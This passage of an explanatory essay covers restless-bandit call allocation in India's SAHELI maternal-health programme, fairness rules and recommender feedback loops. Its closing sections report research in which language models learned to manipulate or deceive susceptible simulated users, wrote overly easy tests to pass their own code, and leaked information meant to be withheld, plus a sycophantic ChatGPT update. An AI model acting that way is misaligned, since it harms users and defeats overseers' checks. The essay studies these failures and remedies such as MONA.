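Ordinary significance tests also don't suit these trials, because they require the women's outcomes to be independent. Here, whether one woman gets a call depends on the indices of the others. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) compares the women who got calls with the women in the control group whom the same rule would have picked. This leaves out the many women the rule would not pick, and it usually cuts the width of the confidence intervals by more than half. The paper's reanalysis confirmed the conclusions of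 the decision-focused trial.

### SAHELI in use

ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April 2022 under the name SAHELI. By the time the project ended in summer 2025, it had served more than 350,000 mothers. The team had expected it to reach a million by the end of 2023.

The 2023 paper by Verma and colleagues compares 5,000 women under SAHELI with an equal number who got no calls, matched on starting engagement and background. Over three months, SAHELI prevented 30.5% of engagement drops. It also added an average of 12 seconds of listening per woman, a small gain compared with a weekly message of a minute or more. The quarter of women who had listened least beforehand gained an average of 39 seconds, accounting for about four-fifths of the total gain.

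The team also changed the model after finding that a first call brought back about 30% of women who had stopped listening, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20%. They lengthened the minimum gap between calls from three weeks to twelve, and the index calculation treats this gap as permanent. In the later health studies, each woman could get only one call.

### From listening to health

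Listening is useful only if it changes what mothers know or do. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, followed 60,464 women and found that the calls raised listening, but they could not establish an effect on health knowledge. Their final comparison covered 218 pairs, chosen because the woman who got a call listened more afterwards, which should have favoured the calls.

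A second study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), enrolled 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts. About 35% of the eligible women in the treatment group were selected for one call each. Months later, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in asked about her health and her baby. The study highlights results from the first two cohorts for three of the 22 questions.

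| Question | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's birth weight (score) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.008 |

The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that AI-based calls improve health behaviour. The iron result misses the usual 5% threshold. With 22 questions, we would expect about one result below that threshold by chance, and none of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of questions. The third cohort showed no difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues think is because its women were already listening more.

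The birth-weight question, which the study presents as a test of what mothers know, may instead reflect how heavy the babies were. An answer counted as correct only if the weight was 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, which is the usual threshold for low birth weight. In each group, 99% of mothers said they knew the weight. The survey also included only those treated women who had picked up the health worker's call, while the control group included women who might not have picked up. People who answer calls may be more likely to take their pills even without the health worker's call.

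### How an index can pass over a group for good

ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favour women with less education and lower incomes, and it did. Women with little or no formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those who got calls. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those who got calls. A group's share of the calls may differ from its share of the benefit. ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion, so nobody can check how the calls were distributed across those groups.

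The index doesn't guarantee such a result. It measures how much a call helps, and calls may help least the women whose lives are hardest. Suppose a third woman, Chitra, shares a phone with her family. Her chance of starting to listen again is 5% without a call and 10% with one. Once engaged, she stays engaged 90% of the time. Her index is 0.19, about a fifth of Asha's. Now suppose there are 100 women like Asha and 100 like Chitra, and ten calls a week, all to women who have stopped listening. The long-run average number of engaged women is as follows.

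| Ten calls a week | Asha's group | Chitra's group | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 50 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| Highest index first | 65 | 33.3 | 98.3 | 31.7 |
| Two reserved for Chitra's group | 62 | 34 | 96 | 28 |
| Five for each group | 57.5 | 35 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| All for Chitra's group | 50 | 36.7 | 86.7 | 13.3 |

About 35 women in Asha's group are unengaged in any week, and at least one of them always has a higher index than Chitra. Chitra's group therefore never gets a call, and the gap between the groups nearly doubles. Planning ahead closed the gap in the lending example at the start because loans did the most for the group that was behind. Here the planner accounts for the same kind of feedback but widens the gap, because calls do more for the group that is ahead.

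A limit of one call per woman spreads the calls more widely, but staff will still never reach Chitra's group if new women with high indices enrol as fast as staff can call them. At mMitra's 2023 rates, this would happen if such women made up more than about a fifth of new enrolments.

The exclusion can become harder to reverse because the program learns what a call does for a cluster only from the women in that cluster who were called. Mate and colleagues found a few clusters with no such records and filled in the missing values with a rule of thumb. If the estimate for Chitra's cluster is too low, its women get no calls, and the next round of training has no new data to correct the mistake. The program calls the women with the highest index, which includes no bonus for uncertainty, unlike LinUCB's scores or those of the exploring algorithm in hiring.

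### Fairness rules and what they cost

*Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) aims to prevent this kind of starvation. Its rule forbids an algorithm from giving one arm a higher chance of being chosen than another if choosing the other would bring more reward in the long run. This rule alone would still let the planner ignore Chitra, because a call to Asha brings more reward. Chitra is helped by the method used to satisfy the rule, the softmax, which gives every option a chance that grows with its value but never reaches zero.

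How much it helps depends on the softmax multiplier. If the values are the indices, 0.96 for Asha and 0.19 for Chitra, a multiplier of 1 picks Asha about twice as often as Chitra, and a multiplier of 5 picks her almost 50 times as often. Li and Varakantham report no significant loss of total reward in their simulated benchmarks.

Other rules guarantee a minimum, as some fair versions of ordinary bandits do. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (2021) keeps each arm's chance of selection between a lower and an upper bound and maximizes reward within them. If the lower bound in the example is 1% a week, Chitra's group gets at least one call a week on average, and the total number of engaged women falls by about 1.2. But a woman who enrols halfway through pregnancy stays in the programme for about 72 weeks, and at 1% a week she has nearly a 50% chance of never getting a call.

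A stricter rule, in Li and Varakantham's *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), requires the algorithm to choose every arm at least once in each fixed period. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) criticizes this rule for ignoring differences between arms. ARMMAN also couldn't follow it, because it has enough calls for only a fifth of the women. Wang, Xiong and Li (2024) require the algorithm to choose each arm at least a set share of the time in the long run, but that guarantees little to a woman who stays for only about 72 weeks.

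A rule for whole groups is more practical. Killian and colleagues divide the budget between groups to maximize social welfare, and the division depends heavily on how one measures welfare. Making the worse-off group as well off as possible means giving all ten calls to Chitra's group, which lowers the total from 98.3 to 86.7. If the goal is instead to maximize the product of the two groups' engagement rates, another common measure, all ten calls still go to Asha's group.

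How much engagement a minimum share loses depends on how unequally calls help the two groups. Reserving two of the ten calls for Chitra's group loses about 16% of the engagement that the calls add, and an equal split loses 39%. If a call helped both groups equally, a minimum share would lose nothing. Even the equal split leaves a larger gap between the groups than making no calls. These rules control who gets calls, so a fair share of calls doesn't imply that the groups end up closer together.

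The paper that introduced SELLF, the lending algorithm for missing repayment data, misdescribes two of these works. In an appendix, Valdrighi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, Li and Varakantham's *Efficient Resource Allocation*, and Wang, Xiong and Li as research on long-term fairness in bandits, and say that "the classical bandit assumption that actions do not influence future contexts" removes long-term feedback loops from this research. That is true of Chen and colleagues, whose contexts come from a fixed distribution. The other two study restless bandits, where choosing an arm affects its next state. Their fairness rules, though, govern how often the algorithm chooses each arm and don't measure any gap between groups in the arms' states.

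### What restless bandits still leave out

The model treats the women as independent except for the shared budget, but a mother who listens may pass on what she hears or encourage a neighbour to listen. Suppose Chitra has five neighbours like Asha who have stopped listening, and each week in which Chitra is engaged raises each neighbour's chance of starting again by 5 percentage points. Each week of Chitra's engagement is then worth about 1.8 instead of 1, and her index rises from 0.19 to about 0.35. An index calculated for each woman alone can't include this effect. Influence between women would also affect the trials, because the calls look less useful than they are if the control group hears the advice second-hand.

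The two-state model also assumes that a call directly affects only the following week, after which the woman moves between states with the same probabilities as before. Some calls have longer effects. A year after the calls, the SAHELI team reached 134 women or relatives who remembered them. About half said they listened more regularly after learning more about the programme, and another 21% said they did so because the health worker had corrected the delivery date, time slot or phone number. A corrected phone number changes a woman's chances of listening for the rest of the programme, so the model undervalues that call.

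The model also ignores how long a woman has been silent. It puts someone who missed last week's message in the same state as someone who has missed ten in a row, although the second is probably harder to bring back. Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, found that a model of this kind was a poor fit for Kilkari, a larger Indian programme, and proposed a restless bandit that uses more of each woman's history. A longer history makes the predictions more realistic, but it also means the program needs to know the effect of a call for more patterns, and calls are ARMMAN's scarcest resource.

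## Recommenders and chatbots that can change their users

In the patrol example, an algorithm that accounted for its effect on crime caught more crimes by letting more of them happen. A recommender that accounts for its effect on people could similarly change their tastes and habits to increase its reward. Leaving feedback out of the model was a shortcoming in most of the cases so far, but it may also be a safeguard in systems that choose what people watch, hear or read, because a learner that can't represent its influence on users can't choose recommendations for the sake of that influence.

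### A user whose willingness to click changes

There are real gains from modelling the loop. Google's ad experiments showed that people who see poor ads gradually become less willing to click on any ad. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, turn this into a bandit problem. Each item has two numbers that the platform doesn't know. One, r, is the chance that a fully willing user clicks on it. The other, b, is the level of willingness that the user would settle at if the platform showed them nothing else. The user's current willingness q lies between 0 and 1 and moves towards the b of whatever item the platform shows:

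next q = (1 − λ) × q + λ × b

The user clicks with probability q × r, where q is the user's current willingness to click. The platform sees the clicks but not q. λ sets how fast willingness changes. If λ is 0, willingness stays fixed and the problem is a standard bandit. If λ is 1, willingness depends only on the last item shown. When the platform repeats one item, the formula produces the same exponential curve that Google's researchers measured, so similar experiments could estimate λ.

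Suppose λ is 1 and the platform has two items. A clickbait story has r = 0.8 and b = 0.25, and a good article has r = 0.4 and b = 1.

| Schedule | Clicks per showing |
|---|---|
| Always clickbait | 0.20 |
| Always the good article | 0.40 |
| Alternating | 0.45 |

At any level of willingness, the clickbait earns twice as many clicks as the article. An algorithm with low ordinary regret therefore ends up showing clickbait almost every time, and earns less than half of what alternating would. Khosravi and colleagues prove that every algorithm with low ordinary regret fails this way on some problems. In their simulations, three well-known algorithms also failed when λ was below 1. The researchers measure regret against the best sequence of items, because always showing the same item may not be good enough.

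Learning is difficult because a click depends on both r and the user's willingness, q. The method separates the two by controlling q. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the platform knows that the good article restores willingness. Showing that article 21 times closes more than 99% of the gap between q and 1. The platform then shows the clickbait once, and the chance of a click is almost exactly the clickbait's r. It repeats this enough times to estimate r, which is 0.8 here. Next, it shows the clickbait over and over until willingness settles at the clickbait's b. The click rate is now r × b, or 0.2, and dividing by 0.8 gives b = 0.25. With estimates for every item, the platform can calculate a good sequence. The method also works, with some changes, when the platform doesn't know which item restores willingness.

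When willingness changes at a moderate rate (moderate λ), regret with K items and T rounds is on the order of K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If willingness barely changes over the T rounds, an ordinary bandit algorithm is good enough. If it changes almost at once, the best sequence alternates between at most two items, so the learner can treat each pair as one arm, and its regret grows with the square root of T.

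These results come from theory and simulation, and the measurements would be slow on a real platform. A user who sees 20 items a day would spend about a day on the restoring article for each measurement of another item's r. The platform would have to pool measurements across users and assume that they all react alike. The model also represents each user by one number, their willingness to click on anything, so it can't describe someone who switches from local news to conspiracy theories.

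### Podcasts that people return to

The best live evidence comes from Spotify, an audio-streaming company whose recommender used to promote the podcasts that people were most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, replaced this with a score that also counts what happens afterwards:

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

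Return days are the number of days in roughly the next two months on which a new listener comes back to the show. A show that 10% of people would try and then return to on two days scores 0.3. A show that 6% would try and then return to on nine days scores 0.6, so it ranks higher, although the old system would have promoted the first.

In a one-week test in 12 countries, each user received one recommendation on the app's home screen. The new score and the old system picked the same show for 37% of users. Among the other 63%, people who got the new score's pick spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show over 60 days than people who got the old system's pick, though fewer of them tried it. A larger test changed the ranking of one row of recommendations for nine weeks. In the eighth week, people with the new ranking spent 1.7% more time on podcasts across the whole app. The effect took many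 weeks to develop, so a short test would have understated it.

The 81% and the 1.7% are consistent because the first is for only one show and the second is for all podcast listening. Measuring the effect of one recommendation on everything a person does in the app is very hard. Maystre and colleagues compare it to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Their method avoids this problem by assuming that recommending a show affects later listening to that show only. In one analysis, this cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method. However, the assumption leaves out boredom, annoyance, and listening that replaces other listening.

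If the system waits 60 days for each result, it learns nothing about new shows until they are two months old. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, avoid this delay by updating their estimates every day. They use older shows to learn how the first days of listening predict the rest, then apply this to new shows and track how uncertain each prediction is. In simulations with Spotify data, an algorithm that used only whether people came back on the second day kept choosing worse shows than were available. The daily updates did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that gets all 60 days of data immediately.

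A two-month live test compared daily updating with Maystre and colleagues' method. With daily updating, first listens per recommendation seen rose by nearly 30% for recently released shows, and 60-day listening per recommendation rose by more than 50%. Across all shows in the recommendation row, 60-day minutes per recommendation rose by more than 10%, though first listens fell slightly. Spotify has since adopted daily updating for its podcast recommendations. The live version doesn't explore deliberately, so the test supports the use of early signals more than the bandit algorithm.

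In their bandit model, each day brings a new set of users, so no recommendation affects a later context and the standard assumption holds. But the reward covers 60 days of a listener's behaviour, so a recommendation gets a higher reward if it creates a habit. Whether a system has an incentive to change people therefore depends on how long after an action its reward is measured, and depends little on whether the system is a bandit.

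### The case for a short-sighted system

A platform that optimizes later engagement can gain by changing what people want. Suppose a reader clicks on 50% of varied news stories and 30% of outraged ones, but after ten outraged stories acquires a taste for them and clicks on 70%. A myopic recommender shows varied news. A planner that expects to show n more stories compares 0.5n clicks from varied news with 3 + 0.7(n − 10) from outrage, and switches to outrage if n is more than 20. The planning lender accepted early losses on low scorers because of the same kind of calculation, but it was investing in a change that borrowers presumably wanted. The recommender's calculation doesn't depend on whether the reader wants to change.

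Gilbert and colleagues describe how this could happen on social media. Current recommenders have short horizons, which makes it hard for them to distinguish content that people value from content that only gets a reaction. A longer horizon could help, but the system might also learn to recognize when someone is about to leave and show them whatever keeps them there. It would then be hard to tell recommendations that users value from ones that addict them to the service.

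They write that contextual bandits "are not optimized to be manipulative". The algebra in the opening section shows why. A bandit in the news example would never give up clicks now to create a taste for outrage.

The argument is about incentives, so it doesn't imply that a bandit leaves people unchanged. The learner that showed only clickbait cut its users' willingness to a quarter without any planning. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that news feeds ranked stories by predicted clicks and so encouraged publishers to write clickbait.

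Removing a system's incentive to change people is different from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, prefer removing the incentive in many cases, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument, and a system shouldn't try to prevent that.

### Simulated users with movable tastes

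In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested how much the horizon matters. They simulated users because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. Each user's taste is a position on a circle, and items that match it produce more engagement. Tastes drift towards positions that the user expects the recommender to serve well. All users start near 130 degrees, but the researchers made users' choices more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

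They compared a myopic recommender with one that maximizes total engagement over the whole interaction. To measure unwanted change, they also scored each system's recommendations against the tastes the user started with and the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A low score means that the system is serving tastes the person probably wouldn't have had without it. They then trained versions of both recommenders to maximize the sum of engagement and these two scores.

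| Recommender | Engagement with current tastes | Score on starting tastes | Score on tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, trained on the sum | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, trained on the sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one and concentrated users' tastes in one spot. By the end, it was showing users things that they would, on balance, have disliked earlier. The myopic recommender moved people in the same direction, but less. This supports Gilbert and colleagues' argument, but it also shows that myopia only partly protects users' tastes. Training the long-horizon system on all three scores protected them much more than making it myopic did, but reduced its engagement by 30%, to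 about 8% below the myopic system's.

These results come from training on the simulated users themselves. A real platform would have to train on a model of its users, so the researchers also learned one from past recommendations and choices. The ranking of the systems stayed the same with the learned model, but at least in this test, the model was least accurate for the system that most needed checking, the long-horizon recommender trained without the extra scores. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for that recommender, when the true figure was 3.36. For the recommender trained on all three, it estimated 15.15, when the true figure was 15.52.

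Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would benefit from changing its users, and they note that this isn't true of every real platform. The experiment therefore can't show how often recommenders change their users in practice.

### When the training process looks ahead

A system can give up immediate reward to change its surroundings even when its designer made the learner short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues show this with a game in which an agent's reward depends partly on its own previous move. In each round, the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating therefore earns 0.5 more per round than always defecting, but a learner with a discount factor of zero should defect because it counts only the current round's reward. Defecting is the intended behaviour in this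 test, and cooperating stands for anything that gives up reward now to shape the future, such as cultivating a user's taste for outrage.

Ordinary learners almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each was still learning from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate had higher rewards at selection time because of their earlier cooperation. The selection step therefore favoured cooperation, even though no individual learner was optimising for long-term reward.

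A short-sighted agent can still act as if it valued future rewards, even without an outer selection step. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of zero. The agent took the action with the higher estimate except in one round in ten, when it picked at random. While it mostly cooperates, 95% of its cooperative moves follow another cooperative move and earn 0, and the rest earn −1, so they average −0.05. While it mostly defects, its defections average −0.45 by the same reasoning. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but because the agent compares averages from different periods, it can end up with a higher estimate for cooperating.

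Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that rotates the learners through copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates then benefits the next agent instead of itself, so selection no longer favours cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary learners in most cases, but with small populations and frequent selection the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

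The remedy failed in their simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing a reader a story always increases their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike the top story come back less often. The system is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, and it can improve its score by learning about its readers or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict. Over 20 runs, systems tuned with population-based training became accurate faster than ordinary ones, and they caused larger changes in both the readers' interests and the mix of readers. Above 60% accuracy, they also caused more change than equally accurate ordinary systems. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. If the types were social groups, the service would have lost every group but one while its accuracy kept improving.

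Companies also run an outer selection step when they choose which version of a system to keep. Engineers might train a recommender on clicks alone, run several versions for two months, and keep the one with the most returning users. This favors versions that change people's habits in ways that bring them back. Long experiments that reveal carry-over can therefore restore the incentive to change users that a short-sighted learner was supposed to remove. Krueger and colleagues' evidence comes from toy environments built so that users would change, so we can't tell from it how strong this pressure is on a real platform.

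### Stable systems and changed users

Recent theory gives platforms a reason to expect that their systems will stop changing, which they might find reassuring. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions alter the data on which the company later retrains them. A model chosen at random from the sequence that a low-regret learner produces is stable on average, meaning that no single fixed model would have beaten the sequence's average error on the data it generated by more than the regret divided by the number of rounds. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, this bound is about 0.001 after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

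Unlike earlier results, this one doesn't require that people react only mildly to changes in the model. It covers the example from the lending section in which everyone's outcome contradicts the latest prediction, so retraining on the latest data never settles. In that example, a learner that trains on all past data settles near 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25, and no fixed prediction would have done better on the outcomes that occurred.

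Stability has the same limitation as ordinary regret, because both compare alternatives on data that the system itself produced. The learner that shows only clickbait has settled in a similar sense. With its users' willingness down to 0.25, nothing it could show would get more clicks, and its records don't show that those users were once four times as willing. Farina and Perdomo's theorem therefore gives some assurance against runaway retraining, but a stable system may have changed its users a great deal before it settled.

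### Chatbots trained one reply at a time

Companies usually train chatbots partly by having them reply to prompts, scoring each reply with a separate model trained on people's ratings, and making high-scoring replies more likely. If the prompts come from a fixed collection and each reply gets its own score, this is a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the reply as the action. But in a real conversation, the reply influences what the user writes next, what they believe afterwards, and whether they come back.

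A short horizon only removes the incentive for manipulation that is rewarded later, and flattery can earn a good rating immediately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately.

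Manipulation is hard to find when it occurs in few conversations. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and having another model screen out bad replies. Both helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler. The researchers simulated the users and chose which ones were susceptible, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable.

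A milder version of this happened with ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days of releasing it because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The following month, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small-scale tests with users before the launch had looked favourable.

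### Letting an overseer judge the future

Chatbots increasingly carry out tasks with many steps, where a purely myopic learner would perform badly. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a compromise. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it for its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the future, so what happens later doesn't affect the action's score.

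Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a budget, and the system can reply in three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Rating now | Reward from later use | Overseer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Teaches the method | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Encourages the user to bring back every decision | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

A myopic learner gives the answer. A learner that counts later use at a discount factor of 0.9 encourages dependence, which is worth 2.3 in total, compared with 1.5 for giving the answer. Under MONA, teaching the method scores highest, at 0.8. But this result depends on the overseer's judgement. If the overseer mistook dependence for satisfaction and rated it +0.4, encouraging dependence would score highest, at 0.9.

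The overseer's rating in MONA and the penalty in HeartSteps both account for an action's later effects. HeartSteps predicts those effects from data on how users respond, while MONA relies on a person or a trusted model. This makes MONA less accurate when the overseer lacks foresight, but it also keeps the learner from discovering a high-reward way of influencing people that the overseer would reject.

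In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. MONA prevented this by not rewarding the test-writing step when the program later passed. In another task, a model prepared an anonymized account of a loan application and then decided on the application. With ordinary training, it learned to pass along information the account was supposed to leave out, and MONA prevented this too.

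A system trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. MONA also doesn't help if the system can cheat within a single step, for example by flattering the user. These tasks had no human users whose preferences could change, so applying the results to manipulation in conversation is an extrapolation.

### Measuring influence without rewarding it

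A company can measure the long-term feedback loop even if it leaves the loop out of a learner's objective, which is why Gilbert and colleagues want a monitoring plan for every bandit. The risk depends on how the company uses the results. If it chooses between versions by their long-term engagement, it brings back the incentive to change users, but if it uses the measurements only to reject versions that change people too much, it selects against large changes.

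Such a limit needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations, and a platform could approximate this by giving a small group of users random or unpersonalized ones for several months. But the limit would then apply to any difference from that group, including changes people welcome. Someone who finds a science podcast through Spotify and listens to it every week has changed compared with someone who got random suggestions. Spotify counts that as a success in its tests, and a penalty on all change would discourage it. Asking people later whether they are glad of the change would help to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, although a system that had changed their tastes might also have changed their answer.

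This favours a short horizon when engagement is the only available reward and the main worry is that the system will cultivate tastes or dependence. It favours modelling the effects when the reward tracks something people probably want for themselves, such as being able to repay a loan or keep walking. Podcasts fall in between. Returning to a show for two months is better evidence that a listener likes it than a first click is, but people also return to things they would rather give up.

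We can't tell from averages which of these is happening. The 1.7% rise in podcast listening could mean that everyone listened slightly more, or that about one listener in 60 doubled their time and nobody else changed. Maystre and colleagues checked for this in their smaller test and found that the median listener's minutes with the recommended show rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners didn't produce the gain. Checking for manipulation would also require looking at the people who changed most and the groups they belong to.
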